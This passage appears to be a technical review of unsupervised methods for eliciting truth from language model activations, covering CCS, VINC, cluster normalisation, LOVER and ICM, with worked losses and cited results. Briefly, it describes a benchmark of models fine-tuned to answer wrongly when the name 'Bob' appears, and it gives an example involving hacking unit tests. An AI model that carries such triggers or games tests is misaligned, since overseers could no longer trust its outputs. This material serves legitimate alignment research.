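4. **Train a probe.** The probe is p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b), where φ(x) is the activation after step 3, θ is a direction, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

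   L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

   L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

5. **Average the two outputs.** Both p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) should be the probability that the answer is "Yes", so the final score for the question is ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)]. The probe's answer depends on whether the score is above or below 0.5.
6. **Settle which end means "true".** The losses treat a set of answers and its exact reversal alike. Burns and colleagues compared both readings with the correct answers to the test questions and kept the more accurate one.

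The last step uses true labels, though only one bit of information from them. It also prevents the reported accuracy from falling below 50%.

The table shows the losses for a single pair with different probe outputs.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
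| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

If the question is whether Canberra is the capital, the first row is a fairly confident right answer and the second is an equally confident wrong one, but their losses are identical. The third row is the degenerate answer, which is perfectly consistent but gives no information about which statement is true. Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to penalise it. The confidence loss would be useless alone, because a probe could bring it to zero by calling both statements false, as in the last row.

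A contrast pair is the smallest possible component of the kind found in the capital example. It has two statements, one "opposite" link between them and two consistent labellings. No logical relation connects one pair to another.

### Results on the original models

Burns and colleagues tested six models that are now old and weak: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0. They used ten datasets, which covered review sentiment, text topics, entailment between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. Most datasets had 1,000 questions, each in about nine wordings.

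Averaged across all models except T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on true labels reached 83.7%. CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% on T5, but on RoBERTa it was about two points less accurate than the model's own answers.

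Two further results suggested that what the probe had found was not specific to one dataset. After training only on Amazon product reviews, it averaged 71.8% across the datasets, about the same as when it trained on each dataset separately. When a series of wrongly answered questions preceded the prompt, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. However, Burns and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the preceding answers were correct, which weakens the second result as evidence. The unfamiliar format may have hurt the model's output more than the false answers did.

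The reported accuracy of CCS is less impressive when compared with that of random directions. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) ran CCS on five datasets and found an average accuracy of 71%, while random directions averaged 64%. Reversing a direction reverses all its answers, so random directions would average exactly 50% if nobody picked the more accurate of the two orientations for each one. Some of the accuracy of CCS must also come from that choice.

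Researchers now use CCS mostly as a baseline, as in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a later method scored 91% on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 63% for CCS. CCS is still the simplest case for studying how much consistency alone can achieve.

### Any yes/no pattern reaches the optimal loss

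Burns and colleagues argued that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a model are likely to satisfy. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the CCS losses do not single out truth.

**Theorem 1.** Let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. The probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) has the lowest possible loss, and its averaged score for each question is h(q).

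The proof is one line of substitution:

L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and L_confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 because either h or 1 − h is zero.

The function h could return the correct answer, the most popular answer, or whether the question contains an even number of letters. With n questions there are 2ⁿ such functions. This equals the number of consistent labellings of n separate components when each component has two.

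Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second result for intermediate values.

**Theorem 2.** For any probe p and any yes/no function g, there is a probe that has the same loss as p and whose answers are given by g. We obtain it from p by replacing both outputs with one minus their value wherever p's answer differs from g, and leaving the other outputs unchanged.

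Suppose the outputs for a pair are 0.9 and 0.2, and g requires the opposite answer. The new outputs are 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. The original confidence loss would change from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. Because of the same quirk, outputs of 0.4 and 0.4 have a total loss of 0.20, but outputs of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total loss of 0.40, though neither pair answers the question. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for a symmetric version of the confidence loss,

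min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²,

which is 0.01 both before and after the change. The conclusion doesn't depend on this repair. Swapping the two outputs, to 0.2 and 0.9, also reverses the answer, and it leaves even the original losses unchanged.

### What a linear probe can express

Both theorems allow the outputs for each question to be set separately. A linear probe is far more constrained because it uses the same direction θ for every question. To answer according to the number of letters, it would need a direction in the activations along which "Yes" scores above "No" for questions with an even number of letters and below it for questions with an odd number. There is no obvious reason for a language model to have such a direction. Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorems show that optimal probes for arbitrary features exist, but do not show whether a given kind of probe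 can express them or whether training would find them.

The selection therefore depends on the limits of the probe rather than on negation. In the capital example, sharing one direction acts like adding links between components, because changing the answer for one pair usually changes the answers for others. But these links come from the geometry of the activations. The meanings of the statements don't justify them, as they do the link between "Sydney is the capital" and "the capital is on the coast", and the links may connect popular statements just as well as true ones.

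The amount of data determines how tight the limits are. Suppose each activation consists of 4,000 numbers and there are 1,000 contrast pairs, hence 2,000 activations. Unless the activations happen to line up in some special way, every pattern of answers to the 1,000 questions that contains at least one "Yes" and one "No" has a direction that produces it. Making θ longer then brings the loss as close to zero as desired, so the conclusion of Theorem 1 holds for linear probes too, at least on the training questions. This situation is realistic. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) points out that the datasets for such probes can easily have fewer samples than the activations have dimensions.

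An arbitrary pattern fitted in this way would do no better than chance on new questions. Burns and colleagues found that their probe transferred between datasets, which is good evidence that it detects a real feature of the activations. The transfer is weaker evidence that this feature is truth, because a direction that tracked what most people would answer would transfer equally well.

### Why the most prominent feature wins

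If many directions can reach a low loss, something else has to determine which one training finds. The contrast pairs seem to account for most of CCS's accuracy above chance, and its consistency and confidence losses for very little. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary the most. They applied it to the difference between the two activations in each pair, without either loss. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Scott Emmons that puts plain PCA at roughly 97 to 98% as effective as CCS. Measured from the 50% accuracy expected by chance, PCA achieves about 95% of CCS's gain.

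It would be wrong to conclude that PCA makes no use of negation. Let A be the score of x⁺ along some direction and B the score of x⁻. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS, starts from the identity

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

PCA maximises the left side. The first two terms on the right are large when the scores are spread out, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when A tends to be high where B is low, which resembles consistency. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) make the same connection in the other direction in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* and conclude that CCS favours features with a high variance in the differences. So both methods reward consistency, and reward it most in the most salient feature, meaning the one easiest to pick up without labels.

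CCS also turns out to depend only on differences when it gives its answers. Fry and colleagues note that the averaged score exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) > p(x⁻), which is the same as

θ·[φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻)] > 0.

The constant b drops out, and it doesn't matter whether p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) are sensible probabilities, which they often aren't. On one reading-comprehension dataset, Fry and colleagues trained one probe on UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the question, and another on its decoder, which produces the answer. The encoder probe gave much more confident outputs but was right only 52% of the time. The decoder probe was right 98% of the time, even though its outputs clustered around 0.5.

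Schouten and Bloem tested the consistency and confidence losses separately, on the Llama-2-7B model and five datasets where CCS worked well. For film reviews, the full method averaged 87%. Removing the consistency loss lowered this to 81%, while removing the confidence loss lowered it to 60%. The other four datasets showed the same pattern, and removing the consistency loss lowered their results by at most three points. Preventing the degenerate answer by other means did not make up for removing the confidence loss, so that loss must do more than its designers intended. Schouten and Bloem found that it pulls the probe towards directions of high variance.

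If the activations hardly vary along a direction, its outputs are all close to 0.5 and therefore trivially consistent. Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to the variance along each direction instead. Their version has an exact solution, so unlike CCS it does not depend on a random starting point, and its accuracy is similar. It also indicates when no single feature dominates the differences within pairs. That was the case for the datasets on which CCS was unreliable, including a set of entailment questions where CCS averaged 54% accuracy over 30 starting points.

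These results suggest that CCS finds the truth when truth is the most salient difference within contrast pairs. Farquhar and colleagues showed that other differences can be more salient. For instance, when they inserted a character's opinion into the prompt, the probes often predicted that opinion instead of the truth.

### Could a little more information pick the right feature?

Collin Burns foresaw a version of this problem in 2022. A very capable model trained on human text might represent both whether a statement is true and whether people would call it true. Both features would satisfy negation consistency, so CCS might find the wrong one. But Burns argued that a model would consistently represent only a small number of such truth-like features. Tracking what people in general would say might help a model predict text much more than tracking what one particular celebrity would say about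 every question.

If so, one could list the candidates by repeating the search, each time looking for a low-loss feature only weakly correlated with those already found. Identifying the right one would then take little further information, such as one bit for two candidates or ten bits for 1,024.

Burns also suggested a way to get those bits without labels. On questions that people know they cannot answer, a feature for human opinion should be close to 50/50, whereas a feature for the model's own knowledge could still be far from it. Researchers can choose only questions of this kind, so it doesn't matter that people are overconfident about others.

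Farquhar and colleagues reject the premise that few features besides truth are consistent under negation. Language models can represent very many features, and representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps them predict internet text. Each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent under negation. Adding more consistency conditions wouldn't necessarily help, since a simulated person's beliefs could satisfy those too.

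There can also be many more candidate directions than viewpoints that a model represents. In a simple example, activations have 100 dimensions, one for each of 100 facts, and a text has +1 in a fact's dimension if it affirms the fact and −1 if it denies it. Any direction whose entries are all +1 or −1 then gives a statement and its negation exactly opposite scores. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such directions, and choosing one takes 100 bits, one for each fact. Real activations are unlikely to separate facts this neatly, but a model might store them in groups, such as the claims that one political party accepts and another rejects. Each group whose sign can be flipped independently doubles the number of candidates.

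The test on unanswerable questions relies on the probe's outputs as a measure of confidence, and Fry and colleagues' results show that these outputs can be badly misleading. The test would also fail to exclude the beliefs of a simulated character who was confident about everything. One could use trusted labels instead, but they would have to be for questions on which the candidates disagree. For human opinion and the truth, those are the questions on which people are mistaken or ignorant, and trusted labels are hardest to obtain for them.

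Burns's argument still has some force, because if the candidates are few, finding ten well-chosen anchors would take far less work than finding one for every component. But this advantage depends on how particular models organise what they represent, and negation consistency provides no evidence about that.

### Adding paraphrases and removing distractions

In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere tried to make the search more robust by adding the requirement that a statement and its paraphrases receive the same score. Their method, VINC, looks for a direction with high variance between statements, low variance among paraphrases of the same statement, and a negative correlation between statements and their negations. A variant, VINC-S, can also use some true labels.

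They tested it on the Quirky Models benchmark, a set of models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" does. They trained the probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested whether the probes could separate true from false on harder questions with Bob. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so chance is 0.5.

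All the effects were small. Averaged over the models' layers, the best settings scored 0.648. A PCA method without paraphrases scored 0.611, and taking the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, which requires labels, scored 0.63. Paraphrase consistency may have helped slightly. The explicit negation term lowered this average, and the best settings left it out. EleutherAI describes the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful.

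Paraphrases unsurprisingly have a weak effect. They can rule out a pattern based on wording, such as the number of letters, but not a widespread misconception, which stays the same when the statement is reworded, as the belief about Sydney did.

Laurito and colleagues worked instead on removing distractions. Farquhar and colleagues had devised a test in which half the prompts end with the word "banana" and the other half with "shed". Both members of a contrast pair contain the same word, but comparing them doesn't always cancel its influence, because the word can alter the effect of the answer that precedes it. Suppose changing the answer from "negative" to "positive" raises some score by 3 in the banana prompts and by 1 in the shed prompts. Subtracting each answer's mean score removes the average rise of 2. This leaves a difference of +1 for every banana pair and −1 for every shed pair,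 which is a perfectly consistent yes/no feature unrelated to the question.

Their solution, cluster normalisation, averages the two activations in each pair, clusters the pairs by these averages, and then subtracts the means separately within each cluster. If the clusters match the words, this removes the whole distraction, which is a rise of 3 in the banana pairs and 1 in the shed pairs. Clustering by the averages is meant to keep the clusters from depending on which answer is true. The method still needs each answer to be correct for some pairs in every cluster. If every correct answer in a cluster were "positive", subtracting the means would also remove the effect of truth.

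In the test with random words on Mistral-7B, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and of PCA from 51% to 81%. A probe trained on true labels reached 94%. When the prompts contained a character's opinion, CCS improved from 56% to 77%, but PCA only from 68% to 69%. These gains required no labels, and they show that one can remove some rival features by exploiting how they arise.

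Cluster normalisation doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from the simulated knowledge of a character, as Laurito and colleagues say. They tested this by presenting the answers as coming from a careful Professor Smith who avoids common myths. On a set of claims chosen partly to trick models, this prompt raised the accuracy of CCS from 66% to 76% without cluster normalisation and from 65% to 76% with it. The prompt had changed the truth-like feature itself, and there was no separate distraction to remove.

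### From negation to other logical forms

Appending "Yes" and "No" to a question is a very restricted form of negation. If a direction tracks truth, it should also work when the statement itself contains "not", or when "and" or "or" combines two statements. These requirements could rule out some directions that don't track truth.

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) built a check of this kind for harmful and harmless statements. They took a statement and its opposite and made two versions of each, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", which gives four texts instead of two. Agreeing with the statement should go with disagreeing with its opposite. In models whose scores had this structure, replacing "not" with a meaningless string made the scores less coherent, which suggests that the scores depended on the negation.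 But Sadiekh and colleagues acknowledge that a probe that consistently favours the harmful statements can also pass the check.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, asked whether truth directions survive such changes when the probes have true labels to learn from. They trained several simple probes on plain affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical elements, and tested them on the negations of those statements. The results depended heavily on the language model:

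| Language model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a success in the table means that the probe beat chance, but not necessarily that it was reliable. The weakest model's probes may have responded to whether the words in a statement belong together. Such a probe would wrongly classify "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" as true because the sentence names the right city. Earlier work had blamed similar failures on the probes. Bao and colleagues argue instead that the weaker models' representations were inconsistent, citing the success of simple probes on the most capable model.

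Probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, the only model on which Bao and colleagues tested this. They worked less well for "or" than for "and" on three of the topics. The probes also helped identify correct answers to trivia questions. The model answered 55% of the questions correctly. A probe classified 80% of the model's answers as true, and 64% of those were right.

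This is encouraging for any method that relies on consistency, because a student can only carry correctness over from one statement to a logically related one if its representation of truth is stable across both. The evidence is less encouraging for weaker models, where a direction found with "Yes" and "No" is most likely to fail on an ordinary "not".

Burns and colleagues suggested using conjunctions to determine which end of a probe means "true" without any labels, which negation alone cannot do. For example, the correct labels for "Canberra is the capital", "Sydney is the capital" and their conjunction are true, false and false. Reversing all three gives false, true and true, which is inconsistent because a conjunction with a false part cannot be true. If a probe handles conjunctions properly, this inconsistency distinguishes its answers from their exact reversal.

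However, this doesn't exclude the misconception. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital will label the three statements false, true and false, which is consistent. Bao and colleagues have a related worry about their own probes. Language models learn largely by imitating human text, so a direction that passes every logical test may track the overlap between what is true and what people widely accept.

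## LOVER: linking rival solutions to the same problem

CCS links a statement only to its own negation. When a problem has many possible answers, its solutions can also be linked to each other, because two solutions that end in different numbers can't both be right. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used such links in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* to train a verifier, a small model that scores proposed solutions. Their method, LOVER, trains the verifier on a language model's activations, without using correct answers.

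### The three constraints

The language model first writes several solutions to each problem. To make them differ, Wang and colleagues take the model's most likely opening tokens (words or pieces of words) and start each solution with a different one, then always continue with the most likely next token. They group the solutions by final answer and make two versions of each, one ending in "This is a true answer." and the other in "This is a false answer."

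The verifier is a neural network with two hidden layers. It takes the activations at the last token of each version and outputs a probability that the version is valid. Write pᵢ⁺ for the "true" version of solution i and pᵢ⁻ for the "false" version. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

- A solution is right or wrong but not both. This loss adds up the two CCS losses over all the solutions.
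- Solutions with the same answer share a verdict. For every pair i, j within a group, the loss adds (pᵢ⁺ − pⱼ⁺)² + (pᵢ⁻ − pⱼ⁻)².
- Exactly one answer is right. Pick one solution at random from each of the M groups and call their "true" outputs r₁, …, r_M. The loss is (Σ rₖ − 1)² + H, where H is the entropy of these outputs after rescaling them to sum to 1. Without H, the outputs tended to become equal. H is zero when one answer has all the probability.

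Suppose a problem asks how many pens are left after someone buys three packs of six and gives two pens away. Of six solutions, three leave out the subtraction and get 18, two correctly get 16, and one adds the two pens and gets 20. Each solution yields two statements, one saying that its answer is correct and one saying that it isn't. The twelve statements can be labelled true or false in 4,096 ways. Requiring opposite labels for each statement and its negation leaves 64 of these. Requiring solutions with the same answer to have the same labels leaves eight, and requiring exactly one of the three answers to be correct leaves three.

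| Verifier's outputs | Negation loss | Same-answer loss | Exactly-one loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 16 is right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only 18 is right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only 20 is right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 and 18 are both right | 0 | 0 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| All three are right | 0 | 0 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| Each has probability one third | 0.67 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.77 |

The first three rows have the same loss, so the losses don't favour the correct answer. They don't favour the most common answer either, because the exactly-one loss uses only one solution from each group. A verifier that always accepted the largest number would also reach zero loss, just as CCS can fit any yes/no pattern. So the answer the verifier learns to accept depends on what is salient in the activations.

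The exactly-one constraint can determine which end of the verifier's scale means "true", which CCS needed true labels to decide. With three answers, reversing a consistent labelling would make two of them right, which breaks the constraint. With only two answers, the reversed labelling is also consistent. Problems on which all the solutions agree can still settle the direction, because with one group the loss becomes (r₁ − 1)², which trains the verifier to accept the unanimous answer. Agreement therefore acts as a weak label, which is wrong whenever the unanimous answer is wrong.

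### Results

To choose an answer, LOVER scores each solution with the same average that CCS uses, then picks the group with the highest total score ("sum") or the group containing the highest-scoring solution ("max"). Wang and colleagues tested three small open models from 2024 on four datasets: GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), iGSM (synthetic arithmetic of adjustable difficulty), yes/no questions from HotpotQA, and the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. For GSM8K, they trained the verifier on 7,000 problems and tested it on 1,319 others. They also trained the same network on true labels for comparison.

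| Method | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Average over 12 model–dataset pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Single most likely solution | 36.09% | 48.3% |
| Majority vote | 75.96% | 60.3% |
| LOVER (max) | 70.60% | 59.1% |
| LOVER (sum) | 79.97% | 63.6% |
| Supervised verifier | 83.24% | 65.6% |

With sum scoring, LOVER beats the majority vote by an average of 3.3 points. Wang and colleagues report that it reaches about 95% of the supervised verifier's performance, while the figure calculated from the twelve averages is 97%. The majority vote alone reaches 92%, so the share of the gap between the vote and the supervised verifier that LOVER closes is more informative. That share is about 62% on average and 55% for Llama on GSM8K.

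LOVER's gains vary a lot. On GSM8K, it added 9.3 points for Mistral-7B but only 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, whose vote was already right 89% of the time. On HotpotQA with Qwen, it got three fewer questions right than the vote, out of 458.

The majority vote in these experiments was also a weak baseline. In *ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026), a plain vote over 24 ordinary samples from the same Llama model scored 91.81% on GSM8K, well above even the supervised verifier in the table. Differences in prompts, sampling and answer extraction probably explain most of the gap, so some of LOVER's gain may come from compensating for poorly generated solutions. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain with better samples.

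### What each constraint contributes

Wang and colleagues removed the constraints one at a time, using Mistral-7B. The majority vote scored 43.82% on GSM8K and 41.07% on MMLU-Pro.

| Constraints used | GSM8K, sum | GSM8K, max | MMLU-Pro, sum | MMLU-Pro, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 53.14% | 50.41% | 41.82% | 40.36% |
| Without negation | 51.78% | 34.79% | 40.07% | 37.37% |
| Without same-answer | 52.76% | 44.20% | 41.75% | 40.00% |
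| Without exactly-one | 49.96% | 38.13% | 38.15% | 35.44% |

Without the exactly-one constraint, the verifier tends to label every solution true. This fully satisfies the other two constraints, because each solution is labelled true and not false, and solutions with the same answer get the same label. Labelling every solution false would satisfy them equally well.

The all-true labelling is also easy to learn, because the verifier only has to detect whether the text ends in "a true answer" or "a false answer". CCS removes most of that signal by subtracting each version's mean activation. LOVER's published pseudocode omits this step, so LOVER has to rely on the exactly-one constraint to rule out the all-true labelling.

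The collapse was only partial. If every solution had received the same score, sum scoring would have reproduced the majority vote. Sum scoring beat the vote by six points on GSM8K, so the verifier's scores were still useful there. On MMLU-Pro it was three points worse than the vote, so the scores did more harm than good.

Removing the exactly-one constraint caused the largest drop in three of the four columns. The exception is max scoring on GSM8K, where removing negation lowered the score by 15.6 points and removing exactly-one lowered it by 12.3. Wang and colleagues found that, without negation, the verifier tended to give both versions of a solution the same output. The averaged score is then 0.5 whatever that output is, so it does little to distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

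The same-answer constraint makes little difference with sum scoring, which already combines the scores of solutions with the same answer. The constraint adds six points with max scoring on GSM8K, perhaps because it makes a single misleadingly high score less likely.

### When no sampled answer is right

The constraint that exactly one answer is right combines two claims. The first is that at most one of several different answers can be right, which holds provided the program grouping them recognises ½ and 0.5 as the same number. The second is that at least one of them is right, which is a further assumption, like assuming that Australia's capital is either Canberra or Sydney. If every sampled answer is wrong, the correct labelling marks them all false, but the constraint forbids that labelling, so training pushes the verifier to accept a wrong answer.

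Replacing "exactly one" with "at most one" would make the constraint true for every problem. It would still rule out the shortcut of labelling everything true, but the verifier could then satisfy all the constraints by labelling everything false.

Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by reporting that ten samples from Qwen2.5 included a right answer for 91.43% of GSM8K problems. At that rate, about 600 of 7,000 training problems would violate the constraint. However, the figure is doubtful because it is identical to LOVER's own accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B. The supervised verifier also scored 92.11% with that model, which would be impossible if only 91.43% of problems had a right answer among the samples it chose from. The figure may refer to another model size or be a mistake.

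Harder problems violate the assumption more often. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, sampled eight solutions at a time from the small model Qwen3-1.7B. At least one of the eight was right 76% of the time on a 2024 competition for American high-school students, but only 44% of the time on the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament. The exactly-one constraint would be false for most problems in a set as hard as the tournament's.

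More capable models help, but the samples still limit what a verifier can correct. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 solutions from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, a right answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect verifier would have left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

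### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

The same-answer constraint is sound if the verdict concerns only the final number, but not if it also covers the reasoning. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. Wang and colleagues suggest this limitation as a reason the constraint helps so little.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that manual checks found correct answers with flawed reasoning across models and datasets. They were more common on harder problems, and sampling more solutions didn't remove them. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of that year's leading models on 32 problems where a smaller model had reached the right answer only through flawed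 reasoning. Four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had unsound solutions, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. Rates on ordinary problems are probably lower, since these problems were chosen to expose the fault.

LOVER's constraint gives sound and unsound solutions the same label whenever their answers match. This doesn't matter much for choosing an answer, but it matters more if someone uses the labels to train a student to reason.

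### How much comes from counting votes

Max scoring averages 1.2 points below the majority vote, whereas sum scoring averages 3.3 points above it. Sum scoring would be the same as a majority vote if the verifier gave every solution the same score, so the verifier works better for adjusting the vote than for replacing it.

Max scoring and sum scoring can disagree on the pen problem. Suppose the three solutions ending in 18 score 0.6 each, the two ending in 16 score 0.9 and 0.8, and the one ending in 20 scores 0.2. Max scoring picks 16, but sum scoring picks 18, by 1.8 to 1.7. Under sum scoring, a group of n solutions beats a group of m only if its average score is more than m/n times as high. Two correct solutions would need an average more than 3.5 times as high to beat seven wrong ones, which is impossible if the wrong ones average more than 0.29, because scores can't exceed 1.

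Sum scoring is also much less sensitive than max scoring to the verifier's quality. Wang and colleagues trained the verifier on five layers of Mistral-7B. On GSM8K, max scoring ranged from 32% to 50% and beat the majority vote at only one layer, while sum scoring stayed between 51.8% and 53.1%. A verifier that often fails to identify the best solution can still improve a vote, perhaps by giving less weight to obviously poor solutions.

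But counting can't explain the whole gain, since the majority vote uses the same counts. Weighting the votes doesn't guarantee the same gain either. A rule that weights each solution by the language model's confidence in its answer averaged 60.7% over the twelve pairs, barely above the vote and 2.9 points below LOVER. Zhao and colleagues found that weighting votes with a reward model, a network trained to score solutions, often made them less accurate. With Qwen3-1.7B on a 2025 competition, the weighting lowered accuracy from 46% to 39%.

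### When the commonest answer is wrong

LOVER's accuracy figures show only the number of wrong votes it corrected minus the number of right votes it made wrong. On GSM8K with Llama, the net gain was about 53 questions, which could mean 53 corrections and no new errors, or 150 corrections and 97 new errors.

Cai and colleagues tested a label-free method that starts from the majority vote and overrides it only when further answers from the same model favour the runner-up. Over three models and three mathematics benchmarks, it changed 168 answers, correcting 78 errors and introducing 35, for a net gain of 43 correct answers out of more than 6,000. Most of the methods they tried that overrode the vote more readily, including one that ranked answers by the model's activations, did worse than the plain vote. Activations often reflected the model's confidence in an answer rather than whether the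 answer was right.

Drawing more samples doesn't help if the model favours a wrong answer, just as adding statements about the capital made the vote less accurate when most of the weak labels were wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this kind of error from bad luck in sampling and argue that it generally can't be identified without outside supervision. LOVER's constraints don't identify it either, because they are satisfied equally well whether 16 or 18 is labelled the right number of pens.

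Training the language model itself on such votes can reinforce its errors. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems while three models learned from their own majority answers. Average accuracy rose, mainly because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve. They newly learned only 0.7% of the problems and got worse on 21.6%. Once a wrong answer had won the vote, training reinforced it and the right answer rarely recovered. Most of the damage was in the weaker models. LOVER leaves the language model unchanged, so it avoids this problem unless someone trains the model on the answers LOVER selects.

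Running code can supply some evidence from outside the vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) translated solutions into short programs and gave extra votes to solutions whose answers matched the program's output. Training a small model on these votes instead of plain ones raised its accuracy on a 2024 competition from 15.8% to 20.8%. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs per problem and overrode the vote when at least six produced the same alternative answer. This corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones, whereas asking the same model to reason again rarely changed the vote.

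A program's output is still an imperfect reference. Running a program guards against arithmetic errors, but a model that forgets the two pens given away can just as easily write a program that only multiplies three by six.

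## Internal coherence maximization: consistency combined with what the model can predict

CCS and LOVER enforce relations only among statements about the same question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which also connects different questions. The method looks for labels that a language model could predict from one another, even when the questions share only the kind of judgement they require. For example, if a hundred solutions to arithmetic problems have the right labels, a capable model can infer that "true" means correct and predict the label of the next solution. The model can do no better than chance when the labels follow no pattern it has learned.

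### The score

ICM uses a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text but has had no further training as an assistant. Each example xᵢ is a question with a proposed answer, followed by "I think this Claim is", and its label yᵢ is True or False. The mutual predictability of a labelled dataset D is

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples in D).

To calculate one term, we prompt the model with the other labelled examples and the claim xᵢ, then take the logarithm of the probability it gives to the label yᵢ. This logarithm is never above zero, so a perfectly predictable set of labels scores zero and any other set scores less.

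This measure has a shortcut. If every label is True, the model will confidently predict True for each of them. ICM therefore also counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ),

where c is 1 if the two labels conflict and 0 if they don't. The rules are simple. Two different answers to the same question can't both be true, and neither can "response A is better than response B" and "response B is better than response A". The combined score is

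U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D),

with α usually set to 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are short programs that check other code, and hacking them means passing the checks without solving the problem. Statements 1 and 2 get opposite labels, and so do 3 and 4. The rule against two true statements would also allow both statements in a pair to be false, as in a tie, but the example ignores ties. That leaves four of the 16 possible labellings, and the table shows three of them along with the shortcut. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

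| Labels of statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The third labelling scores badly because it marks both honesty and cheating on tests as harmless, so neither judgement helps to predict the other. The second labelling exactly reverses the first. CCS needed true labels to tell such reversals apart, but ICM can use what the model has learned about the words "harmless" and "true".

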